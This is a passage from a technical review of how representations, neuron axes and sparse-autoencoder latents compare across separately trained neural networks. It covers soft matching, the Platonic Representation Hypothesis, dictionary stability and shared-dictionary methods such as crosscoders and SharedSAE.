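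Networks with similar spaces can still use them differently, so a shared space does not by itself establish a shared causal role. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* examined image classifiers trained to withstand small changes designed to fool them. On ImageNet, the more robust classifiers had more similar representations just before the final layer, according to CKA and three other measures that ignore rotation, but their predictions matched less often. The disagreement arose in the final layer, which turns the representation into a class, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike.

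### Soft matching

A measure that can detect matching neurons has to ignore their order but respond to rotation of the activation space. One-to-one matching does this when two layers have the same number of neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends one-to-one matching to layers of different sizes by letting a neuron divide its match among several partners.

Their method treats matching as a transport problem. Each of the $N_x$ neurons in one layer has $1/N_x$ units of material to send, and each of the $N_y$ neurons in the other must receive $1/N_y$. Let $P_{ij}$ be the amount that neuron $i$ sends to neuron $j$, and $\rho_{ij}$ their correlation. The soft matching score is

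$$s(X,Y) = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}$$

over all plans $P$ that send and receive the right amounts. For layers of equal size, the best plan need not split anything, and the score is the average correlation under one-to-one matching. The two networks in the rotation example score 0.71, compared with a CKA of 1.

Soft matching also avoids best-match pairing's tendency to make a wide layer look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams give an example with two layers of three neurons each, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a third layer, Z, that contains copies of all six neurons. Under best-match pairing, X and Y both match Z perfectly, which might suggest that they are also like each other. Under soft matching, each scores 0.5 against Z, because it has no counterpart for half of Z's neurons. The associated distance, which uses squared differences instead of correlations,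 also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two layers that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

### Rotating the axes gradually

A soft matching score is still hard to interpret on its own, because two layers that share information may score well even along arbitrary axes. Khosla and Williams therefore measured how the score changed as they applied a random rotation $Q$ to one network in steps, as $Q^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 (the network's own axes) to 1 (the full rotation). CKA would stay constant throughout, but the soft matching score should fall as $\alpha$ rises if separately trained networks tend to arrive at the same axes.

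It fell in every comparison, in both early and late layers. The networks were image classifiers that differed in their random seed, their architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or their training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs). Khosla and Williams plotted the results as curves without stating the scores, so their text is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

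Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the tests to recordings from several brain systems and to additional artificial networks. They found that the axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. They also reported advantages of these axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

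The most detailed figures come from language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the rotation test to 12 models from six families, using 627 sentences as inputs. They averaged each coordinate's activations over the tokens of each sentence and compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models. For every coordinate of one model, they found the most correlated coordinate of the other, ignoring signs, and then measured the correlation between the two on held-out sentences.

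The average correlation was 0.27 along the models' own axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop was small but appeared in every pair of models. A second copy of Pythia-160M, trained from a different seed, matched the reference better than any other model did, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by a similar amount. De Varda and colleagues also fitted a rotation to align the two models' axes as closely as possible. On held-out sentences, it gave a much higher score than the original axes. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

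A random rotation lowered the original score by less than 10%. Most of the correlation of 0.27 therefore reflects information that the two layers share along almost any axes, and only the remaining 0.02 is evidence that the axes themselves agree. This agreement seems to develop mostly during training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed in seed and data order, the gap between the correlations on the original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

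The test applies only indirectly to neurons, because de Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, which has no neurons in the sense used here. Feed-forward neurons may match more closely across networks. Averaging over a sentence may also hide units that respond to a single word, the most common kind among Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional image networks than in language models.

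### Why networks might agree on axes

The nonlinearity is an obvious possible cause. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) used new activation functions to give networks a different set of special directions, and after training the activations clustered around those directions instead of the usual axes. However, Robinson (2025) found brain-like specialised neurons in layers without a nonlinearity at their output, and the residual stream doesn't have one either. De Varda and colleagues suggest two other possible causes, but tested neither. Adam, the optimizer commonly used to train language models, scales each weight's update separately, so it treats the coordinates differently from other directions. Coordinates of the residual stream might also inherit their behaviour from the feed-forward neurons that write to them.

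Networks might also agree because their task is hard, since harder tasks have fewer solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a version of this for minimal solutions to hard tasks. If a linear map plus a constant turns one such network's representation into another's, their privileged axes must also align, so the two networks in the rotation example could not both be such solutions. How far this applies to trained networks depends on how close they are to minimal, and many have far more neurons than their task requires.

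Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether particular axes help performance. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an additional objective, either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. For every layer they tried, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. But the objective used a soft matching score, which also falls when networks carry different information. Networks pushed away from the reference might have lost useful information as well as useful axes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the axes.

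### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about shared spaces is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, which doesn't involve axes, neural networks converge towards a common representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data. This should happen whatever the type of data, so a language model and an image model should end up with similar representations even though one has seen only text and the other only pictures.

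Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA, and based their case mainly on a measure of shared neighbours. Take $n$ images with captions, and give the images to one model and the captions to the other. For each pair $i$, find the $k$ other images whose representations are closest to that of image $i$, and the $k$ other captions closest to caption $i$. The score, called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

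$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\mathcal N_k^{a}(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^{b}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal N_k^{a}(i)$ and $\mathcal N_k^{b}(i)$ are the two lists. Apart from an initial step that trims extreme values, the measure uses only inner products between representations, which rotation preserves. It therefore can't detect matching neurons any better than CKA can. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and $k = 10$, and found that more capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

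*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 pairs are too few to test the hypothesis. In such a small collection, a car may have the same nearest neighbours in two models because there are hardly any other cars. With millions of pairs, the nearest neighbour in the image model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car, so the two models can differ even when both neighbours are good matches.

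For one vision model and one language model, the score with $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 when the neighbours came from a collection of 15 million. On average, the two models' lists of ten shared 1.35 neighbours in the small collection and 0.08 in the large one. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data did not show this drop. The overlap between image and text also held steady when $k$ was set to 1% of the collection, but in the large collection that means lists of 150,000 neighbours, which test only coarse similarity. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

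They also found that the advantage of more capable language models levelled off among recent ones. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (2026) disputes this, reporting that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. In its results, image and language models are still much less similar to each other than models of the same type are.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) raise a separate objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that similarity measures depend on the size of the networks. A simple calculation shows how this can happen with CKA. If two layers of $D$ neurons have unrelated, random activations on $N$ inputs, their CKA is about $D/(N+D)$. With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.09 for layers of 100 neurons and 0.5 for layers of 1,000. Wider networks would therefore look more alike even if they had nothing in common.

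When Gröger and colleagues corrected the measures for such effects, most of the growth in CKA with model size disappeared, but the growth in neighbour overlap remained. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving similarity is local, because in a collection of about 1,000 items the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, which again reflects broad categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible criteria for agreement in a lattice, a kind of partial order. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement at the top, while neighbour overlap, its main evidence, is near the bottom.

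### Shared neighbourhoods and individual units

Two representations can have similar neighbourhoods without sharing a single direction. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, demonstrated this with pairs of artificial languages that share higher-level grammar but have different words and lower-level rules. Transformers trained separately on the two languages represented translated sentences most similarly in their middle layers. To explain this, the researchers built a theoretical network that works out the grammar of a sentence step by step. It stores the two languages' information in perpendicular sets of dimensions but still reproduces the same pattern of similarity across layers.

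Doshi and colleagues reserve the word "alignment" for shared coordinates, which allow a readout trained on one language to work on the other without refitting. In a single transformer trained on both languages, alignment emerged when enough of the training sentences mixed the two. This mixing had little effect on the similarity of neighbourhoods.

The Platonic hypothesis could therefore hold for networks with no matching neurons and fail for networks with some. Suppose two layers each have 1,000 independent neurons of equal variance and share exactly one. Their CKA is 0.001 and their neighbourhoods overlap little more than by chance, but the shared neuron has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart. So the drop that Koepke and colleagues found is not evidence against Rosetta Neurons, which are individual units selected from whole layers. Most neuron-matching studies also compare models trained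 on the same type of data, where neighbour overlap did not collapse.

Small collections of images cause the same problem for neurons. But as with the detectors of fur and of dog bodies, a larger collection helps only if it includes images to which the two units respond differently.

Even a perfect map between two spaces does not determine which directions in them are features. In the rotation example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ were the features only because we defined them that way. The pair $b_1$ and $b_2$, or any other rotation of the two axes, describes the same space equally well. Similarly, two dictionaries could span the same subspace without sharing a single latent. Choosing between these descriptions requires a further assumption, such as that each feature is absent from most inputs.

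## Matching sparse features from separately trained dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that each feature is absent from most inputs. In the rotation example, an input with $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$ gives the neurons of network B activations of (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder with the direction of $f_1$ in its dictionary can reconstruct this vector with a single latent, at a sparsity penalty of 1. With B's neuron axes as its dictionary, it would need two latents with values of 0.71 each, at a penalty of 1.41. If the features are rarely active together, training therefore favours the directions of $f_1$ and $f_2$. The same holds in network A, where these directions are the neuron axes. Two separately trained autoencoders could find the same two features even though no neuron in one network closely matches a neuron in the other.

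Researchers match latents instead of neurons because latents may separate features that polysemantic neurons mix. This requires a second round of training, for the autoencoders. If a latent has no partner, the other network may lack the feature, or its autoencoder may have missed the feature or divided it up differently. To tell these apart, one has to know how often latents match between separately trained autoencoders on the same network.

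### Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Towards Universality*, where they also compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba models have no attention and instead carry information forward in a running state that they update at each token. Their layers have no clear equivalent of a transformer's feed-forward neurons, which is another reason to use latents. Both models were trained on the same text, the Pile, and split text into the same tokens.

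The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then used best-match pairing, running both models on a million tokens of web text and recording each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer. They repeated the search with a second Pythia-160M trained from another seed, and again with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

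| Pythia's latents compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Latents of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Latents of a Pythia with another seed | 0.76 |
| New latents of the same Pythia | 0.81 |

The average correlation is only 0.81 when both dictionaries come from the same network, so 0.19 of the Mamba comparison's 0.26 shortfall from a perfect correlation appears without any difference between the networks. Changing the network's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.02. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger, because Mamba's extra layers give the search twice as many candidates.

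The correlations also varied widely around the averages. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matching latents tended to be at the same relative depth, so the partner of a latent in Pythia's sixth layer was usually around Mamba's twelfth. Wang and colleagues found almost no matches between Pythia's feed-forward neurons and the most similar units in Mamba.

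The best-matched latents, with correlations near 1, were mostly simple and typically fired on individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, which lowers their correlation. Latents with very low correlations were mostly uninterpretable. A high correlation therefore partly reflects simplicity, and two latents with a correlation of 0.5 may be as similar in meaning as two with a correlation of 0.95.

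### Comparing directions across models

A latent also has a direction, and one might hope to match latents by direction without running the models at all. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for directions of length one is

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = d_i^{\top}d'_j$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, but it means little when the directions come from different networks and so lie in different spaces. In the rotation example, the direction for $f_1$ is (1, 0) in network A and (0.71, 0.71) in network B, while the direction for $f_2$ in B is (0.71, −0.71). A's direction for $f_1$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both of B's directions, so the measure can't be used to determine which of them represents $f_1$.

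Matching directions by cosine fails more obviously in larger spaces. If the spaces of two models differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the two directions of a shared feature typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. Even the best match among 4,096 unrelated candidates would usually have a cosine below 0.2.

Lan and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing how latents are arranged relative to one another. They pair each latent with the one in the other model that correlates with it most on shared text, then apply two measures that ignore rotation to the paired directions. The first tests whether any two latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. The second finds the combinations of dimensions in the two spaces along which the paired latents line up best. To see whether the pairing matters, they compare each score with the scores of random pairings of the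 same latents.

The researchers found high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, including Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. But these scores cover only selected latents. The researchers removed pairs of latents that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five most activating tokens had no word in common, which raised the scores considerably. In the main results they also removed pairs in which several latents had the same partner. So the result shows that latents that already fire alike are also arranged similarly, but it doesn't show what fraction of latents that is.

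Pairs that are only roughly correct could also score higher than random pairs. Pairing one model's latent for anger with the other's latent for rage, for example, would hardly change the distances. Lan and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on groups of related latents, such as those for emotions, shuffling the pairs only within each group. They report notable similarity in this test too.

### Fitting a rotation

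If two spaces differ only by a rotation, one can find the rotation and undo it. McCann (2026) tried this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, and described the results in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The test applies an autoencoder trained on one copy to the activations of another and measures the explained variance of the reconstruction. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

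Without correction, the scores averaged between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer, and were negative in most layers. McCann then recorded both copies' activations on the same text, in matrices $A$ and $A'$, and computed the rotation (or reflection) that brings them closest together:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I}\|A'O - A\|_F$$

After this rotation, the same autoencoder reached scores between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations looked like random rotations on several tests. This is consistent with de Varda and colleagues' finding that residual stream coordinates match only slightly better than random axes.

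But a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that individual features match. In a much smaller model that McCann also tested, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so aligning the overall shape of two sets of activations may be enough to score well. A more direct test is whether each latent of the autoencoder fires on the same tokens for both copies. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, when 15% to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation helps, but it leaves most of the variation in a typical latent unexplained. This test uses only one autoencoder, so differences between dictionaries can't explain the remaining mismatch. Either the networks represent some things differently, or a rotation is too simple a map between them.

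McCann also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When each copy had its own autoencoder, the best-matching directions had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers, whereas a random rotation should give less than 0.2. This could be because the autoencoders started with the same weights and kept some of their original directions. If so, matched latents would tend to have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be easy to check. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose, whose work comes next, that every autoencoder in the company's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Matches between those autoencoders may partly reflect the shared seed.

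McCann presents the cosine between directions as the standard evidence for universal latents, and criticises earlier work for relying on it. This criticism doesn't apply to the main results of Wang and colleagues or Lan and colleagues, who paired latents by their activations.

### Different dictionaries from one network

Cosine similarity is a fair measure for comparing features from autoencoders trained on the same network, and it gives an estimate of how much the autoencoder alone contributes to failed matches. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two top-k autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The autoencoders saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

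Paulo and Belrose matched latents one-to-one twice, once by their incoming weights (their encoder vectors) and once by their directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. In the version published in 2026, Paulo and Belrose keep both figures, drop an earlier remark that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed, and distinguish more carefully between a latent and the feature it may represent.

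The percentage depends on the threshold. Latents that both matchings paired with the same partner had an average cosine of 0.72, so a threshold of 0.7 probably excludes many of them. Best-match pairing gave almost the same percentage, so the pairing rule matters much less.

Training more autoencoders reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict with 87% accuracy whether the latent would fire. Its assigned partner in another autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. So an unmatched latent isn't necessarily noise, and one autoencoder can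 miss features that another finds.

The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the autoencoder more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the basic $\|z\|_1$ penalty overlapped more than top-k autoencoders, and earlier studies of small autoencoders with this penalty on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. Dictionaries therefore have no single rate of agreement, and anyone comparing two networks has to measure the rate for the same kind and size of autoencoder.

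### Stable and unstable latents

An average rate can be the same whether every latent is somewhat unreliable or some are reliable and others aren't. To find out which is true, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They chose one as a reference and, for each of its latents, calculated the fraction of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's direction.

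This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near the average. About 52% of latents were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were "unstable", meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The average is much higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but their matching rule also required the encoder vectors to match, and they used a different model and a dictionary twice the size.

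Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. According to automatically generated descriptions, unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as a particular string of letters, and stable latents to phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones.

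Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting groups of each to zero, replacing GPT-2's activations with the resulting reconstruction, and measuring how well the model still predicted the next token. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less. Even so, removing the unstable latents worsened predictions only modestly, much less than removing the stable ones did. Counting the latents that two dictionaries share may therefore understate how much the dictionaries agree about how the network works, because the latents that fail to reappear contribute less to its predictions.

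The choice of autoencoder affects stability here too:

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with $\|z\|_1$ penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructs the activations worst. Longer training made top-k autoencoders more stable, but about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

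### Shared subspaces without shared latents

An unstable latent, one that doesn't reappear in a separately trained autoencoder, may be an accident of training or one of several ways to describe something that every autoencoder captures. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that it is often the latter. The directions of unstable latents are concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable ones, and this part is roughly the same in every autoencoder. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one autoencoder worked almost as well on the others.

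By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents fill 59% to 65% of the space's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal, so the classifier's success is stronger evidence than the overlap.

They also built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Top-k autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As in the rotation example, many sets of directions can describe the same plane, so the autoencoders found the plane but not the features.

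This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that crowding causes all the instability in GPT-2. When a feature from one network has no match in another network's dictionary, that is therefore weak evidence that the second network lacks the feature.

### Identical dictionaries, different activations

Two autoencoders with the same dictionary can use it differently. Suppose the dictionary has three directions in a plane, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$. An autoencoder that can use up to two latents at a time can reconstruct the vector (1, 1) perfectly as either $d_1 + d_2$ or $1.41\,d_3$. If one autoencoder uses the first reconstruction and another uses the second, they have no active latent in common on this input, even though their directions match exactly. A researcher who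 pairs latents by correlation could then miss a match that is obvious from the directions.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this point and propose a definition of stability that covers both parts. Take two autoencoders with encoders $\mathbf f$ and $\mathbf f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$, trained separately on unlimited data from the same source. The autoencoder is nearly identifiable if some reordering $\Pi$ of the latents, which may also flip their signs, gives

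$$\|\mathbf f(x) - \Pi\,\mathbf f'(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_D$$

for almost every input $x$, with small error terms $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$. The left-hand condition concerns the latents' values and the right-hand one their directions.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, both conditions hold when reconstruction is good and the directions that might be confused are close enough to perpendicular. Close enough means that, for the set of latents active on either of any two inputs, a combination of their directions has about the same length as its list of coefficients. The three directions in the plane are far from meeting this requirement, since the coefficients (1, 1, −1.41) have length 2 but the combination $d_1 + d_2 - 1.41\,d_3$ is zero. This is why the two descriptions of (1, 1) are interchangeable.

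The values were much less stable than the directions. Nelson and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. After one-to-one matching, the directions had an average cosine of 0.81. The sets of active latents had an overlap of 0.40 (the number active in both autoencoders divided by the number active in either), so about 23 of the 40 were shared. Allowing latents to take negative values, so that one latent can cover two opposite directions, raised the overlap to 0.63 and the average cosine to 0.87, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

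Combining a more powerful encoder with negative values and a penalty that pushes directions apart gave nearly perfect agreement on artificial data. On Pythia-160M, the same combination had the best reconstruction but an overlap of only 0.38. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining difficulty lies in training, which reaches different solutions.

### Stability as a standard

Researchers disagree about whether a good autoencoder has to be stable. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionary stability is important and that top-k autoencoders achieve it, as measured by cosine similarity. This seems to contradict Paulo and Belrose, but differences in training may explain part of the discrepancy, since Nelson and colleagues found that stability depends heavily on the training procedure.

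Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum" for some uses, because if a network has one true mechanism and two autoencoders lead to different accounts of it, at least one account is wrong. Paulo and Belrose doubt the premise, and regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features the network really uses. On their view, two dictionaries can differ and both be useful.

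Stability matters for matching across networks. If a latent doesn't reappear when a dictionary is retrained on the same network, its absence from another network is weak evidence that the networks differ. But stability isn't sufficient, since principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, gives the same directions every time, and these usually aren't interpretable features. Autoencoders with identical starting weights might also agree for reasons unrelated to the network they were trained on.

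### The same-model ceiling

If dictionaries disagree even for one network, a raw matching rate between two networks underestimates what they share. An obvious correction is to divide by the rate for a single network. Suppose that 30% of the latents from network A have a partner among the latents of network B, and that 42% have a partner in a second dictionary of A. (The 42% is borrowed from Paulo and Belrose, while the 30% is made up and is not their figure for Llama.) If B has a fraction $p$ of A's features, and its autoencoder finds each of these as reliably as a second autoencoder on A would, then

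$$0.30 = p \times 0.42, \qquad p \approx 0.71$$

The networks would share about 71% of their features, more than twice the raw rate.

Both rates have to come from the same matching rule. The 42% rate is based on cosines, which work only within one network, so a real calculation would need a single-network rate based on correlations. Dividing the average correlations of Wang and colleagues (0.74 / 0.81 = 0.91) doesn't work either, because an average correlation isn't a fraction of shared features.

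A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all features as equally easy to find. Let $r$ be the chance that a feature reappears in a second dictionary of A, and let $q$ be 1 if network B has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The rate between networks is the average of $r \times q$, and

$$\mathbb E[rq] = \mathbb E[r]\,\mathbb E[q] + \mathrm{Cov}(r,q)$$

Dividing by $\mathbb E[r]$ gives the correct fraction only if the covariance is zero, meaning that easily found features are no more likely to be shared than others. If they are more likely to be shared, the true fraction is lower than the calculated one.

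The difference can be large. Suppose that 40% of A's latents represent easy features, which reappear 90% of the time, and 60% represent hard features, which reappear 10% of the time. The overall rate is $0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42$, as before. The following cases all produce a rate of 0.30 between the networks:

| Case | Easy features shared | Hard features shared | All features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
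| Sharing doesn't depend on ease | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| No hard features shared | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| All hard features shared | 67% | 100% | 87% |

The same two measurements are therefore compatible with anything from a third to almost nine tenths of features being shared.

Easy features may be shared more often, because a feature that appears frequently in text gives an autoencoder more examples to learn from and makes both networks more likely to represent it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fire more often, and Wang and colleagues found that simple latents match best between networks. These findings don't fully agree, since many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 responded to simple things like strings of letters. But if easy features are generally shared more often, the 71% figure is too high.

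Measuring $r$ for each latent would help. One could train many autoencoders on network A, as Gerasimov and colleagues did on GPT-2, and look for partners in B only for the latents that nearly always reappear. For these, the ceiling is close to 1 and needs little correction, provided that B's autoencoder finds them as reliably as A's autoencoders do. This would not test the features that autoencoders often miss. To find those, one could train several autoencoders on B as well. A feature with a 10% chance of appearing in each would have a 61% chance of appearing in at least one of nine, if the chances are independent. But the larger pool of candidates would also produce more accidental matches. One could also train a single dictionary on both networks together, so that each latent is tied to both from the start.

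## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Training a single dictionary on several networks removes the need to match latents afterward, because each latent has a direction in every network's activation space. It also avoids the disagreement between separately trained autoencoders. But the training procedure now creates the match, so when a latent behaves similarly in two networks, researchers have to work out how much of the similarity comes from the networks and how much from the training.

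The evidence that a shared latent provides for a match between networks depends on which networks' activations the encoders take as input, which network determines the active latents, and which networks' activations the decoders are trained to reconstruct.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. Researchers mostly use it for model diffing, which means comparing two models' internal representations to find how the models differ. They usually compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied the method to models with different architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

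Networks A and B read the same text, and the researcher pairs their activation vectors, $h_A$ and $h_B$, at matching points. Each network has its own encoder and decoder. Leaving out constants, the crosscoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\tfrac12\big(W_{enc}^{A}h_A + W_{enc}^{B}h_B\big)\right), \qquad \hat h_A = \sum_i z_i d_i^{A}, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_i z_i d_i^{B}$$

Both encoders contribute to one list, $z$. A top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest entries, and both decoders use those entries for their reconstructions. Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors.

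Each latent therefore has only one value per input. It makes no sense to ask whether latent 17 fires on the same inputs in both networks, because it doesn't have separate values that could differ. Only its directions can differ, and here their lengths are free to vary. To decide whether a latent is shared, researchers usually compare these lengths:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{A}\|}{\|d_i^{A}\| + \|d_i^{B}\|}$$

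A value near 1 means the latent helps reconstruct only A's activations, a value near 0 only B's, and a value near 0.5 both.

### Universal autoencoders, SPARC and SharedSAE

Thasarathan and colleagues developed the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) for vision models in 2025. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen network produces a code for the inputs, and every network's decoder reconstructs that network's activations from the code. If network A is chosen, its encoder alone selects the latents, and network B's decoder learns to turn A's code into B's activations. After training, each network's encoder can be used without the others.

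SPARC, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published in 2026, computes latent values separately for each network. It then sums each latent's values across the networks and keeps the latents with the highest totals, so all networks have the same active latents but with different values. Each decoder reconstructs its network's activations both from that network's values and from those of the other networks.

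*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) changed how the latents are selected. It trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on four language models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The typical size of an activation vector differs between these models by a factor of up to a thousand. When the researchers added up the models' latent values without rescaling them, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total, so its values determined nearly all the selections. SPARC avoids this by scaling every activation vector to length one, which discards its size. SharedSAE keeps the size and instead scales each model's vector of latent values to length one before adding the vectors together. In half of the training steps, it selects the latents for all four models using the values from one model, picked at random, so that each encoder learns to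 work without the others.

| Method | Who selects the latents in training | What the decoders rebuild | What training imposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | All networks together | Each network, from one pooled code | One value per latent for all networks |
| Universal SAE | One random network | Every network, from that network's code | A code that works for every decoder |
| SPARC | All networks together | Each network, from its own values and the others' | The same active latents |
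| SharedSAE | All networks together or one random network | Each network, from its own values and the others' | The same active latents |

### Agreement created by the selection

Suppose a single rule selects a set of latents $I(x)$ for each input $x$, and every network sets its other latents to zero. As long as the selected values are positive, a latent fires in network A exactly when it fires in network B. This would be true even if the two networks represented nothing in common, so matching firing patterns are not evidence of shared representations.

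Correlations have the same problem. Take a latent that the rule selects on a fraction $p$ of inputs. On those inputs, let its values in the two networks be completely independent, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Everywhere else, both values are zero. Over all inputs, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{(1-p)\mu^2 + s^2}$$

If the latent is rarely active and $s$ is a third of $\mu$, the correlation is about 0.9. Nearly all of it comes from the zeros, which coincide because the selection is shared.

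A fairer test lets each network's encoder select its latents independently. When Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on their four language models, the median correlation between models was 0.937 with joint selection and 0.000 with independent selection.

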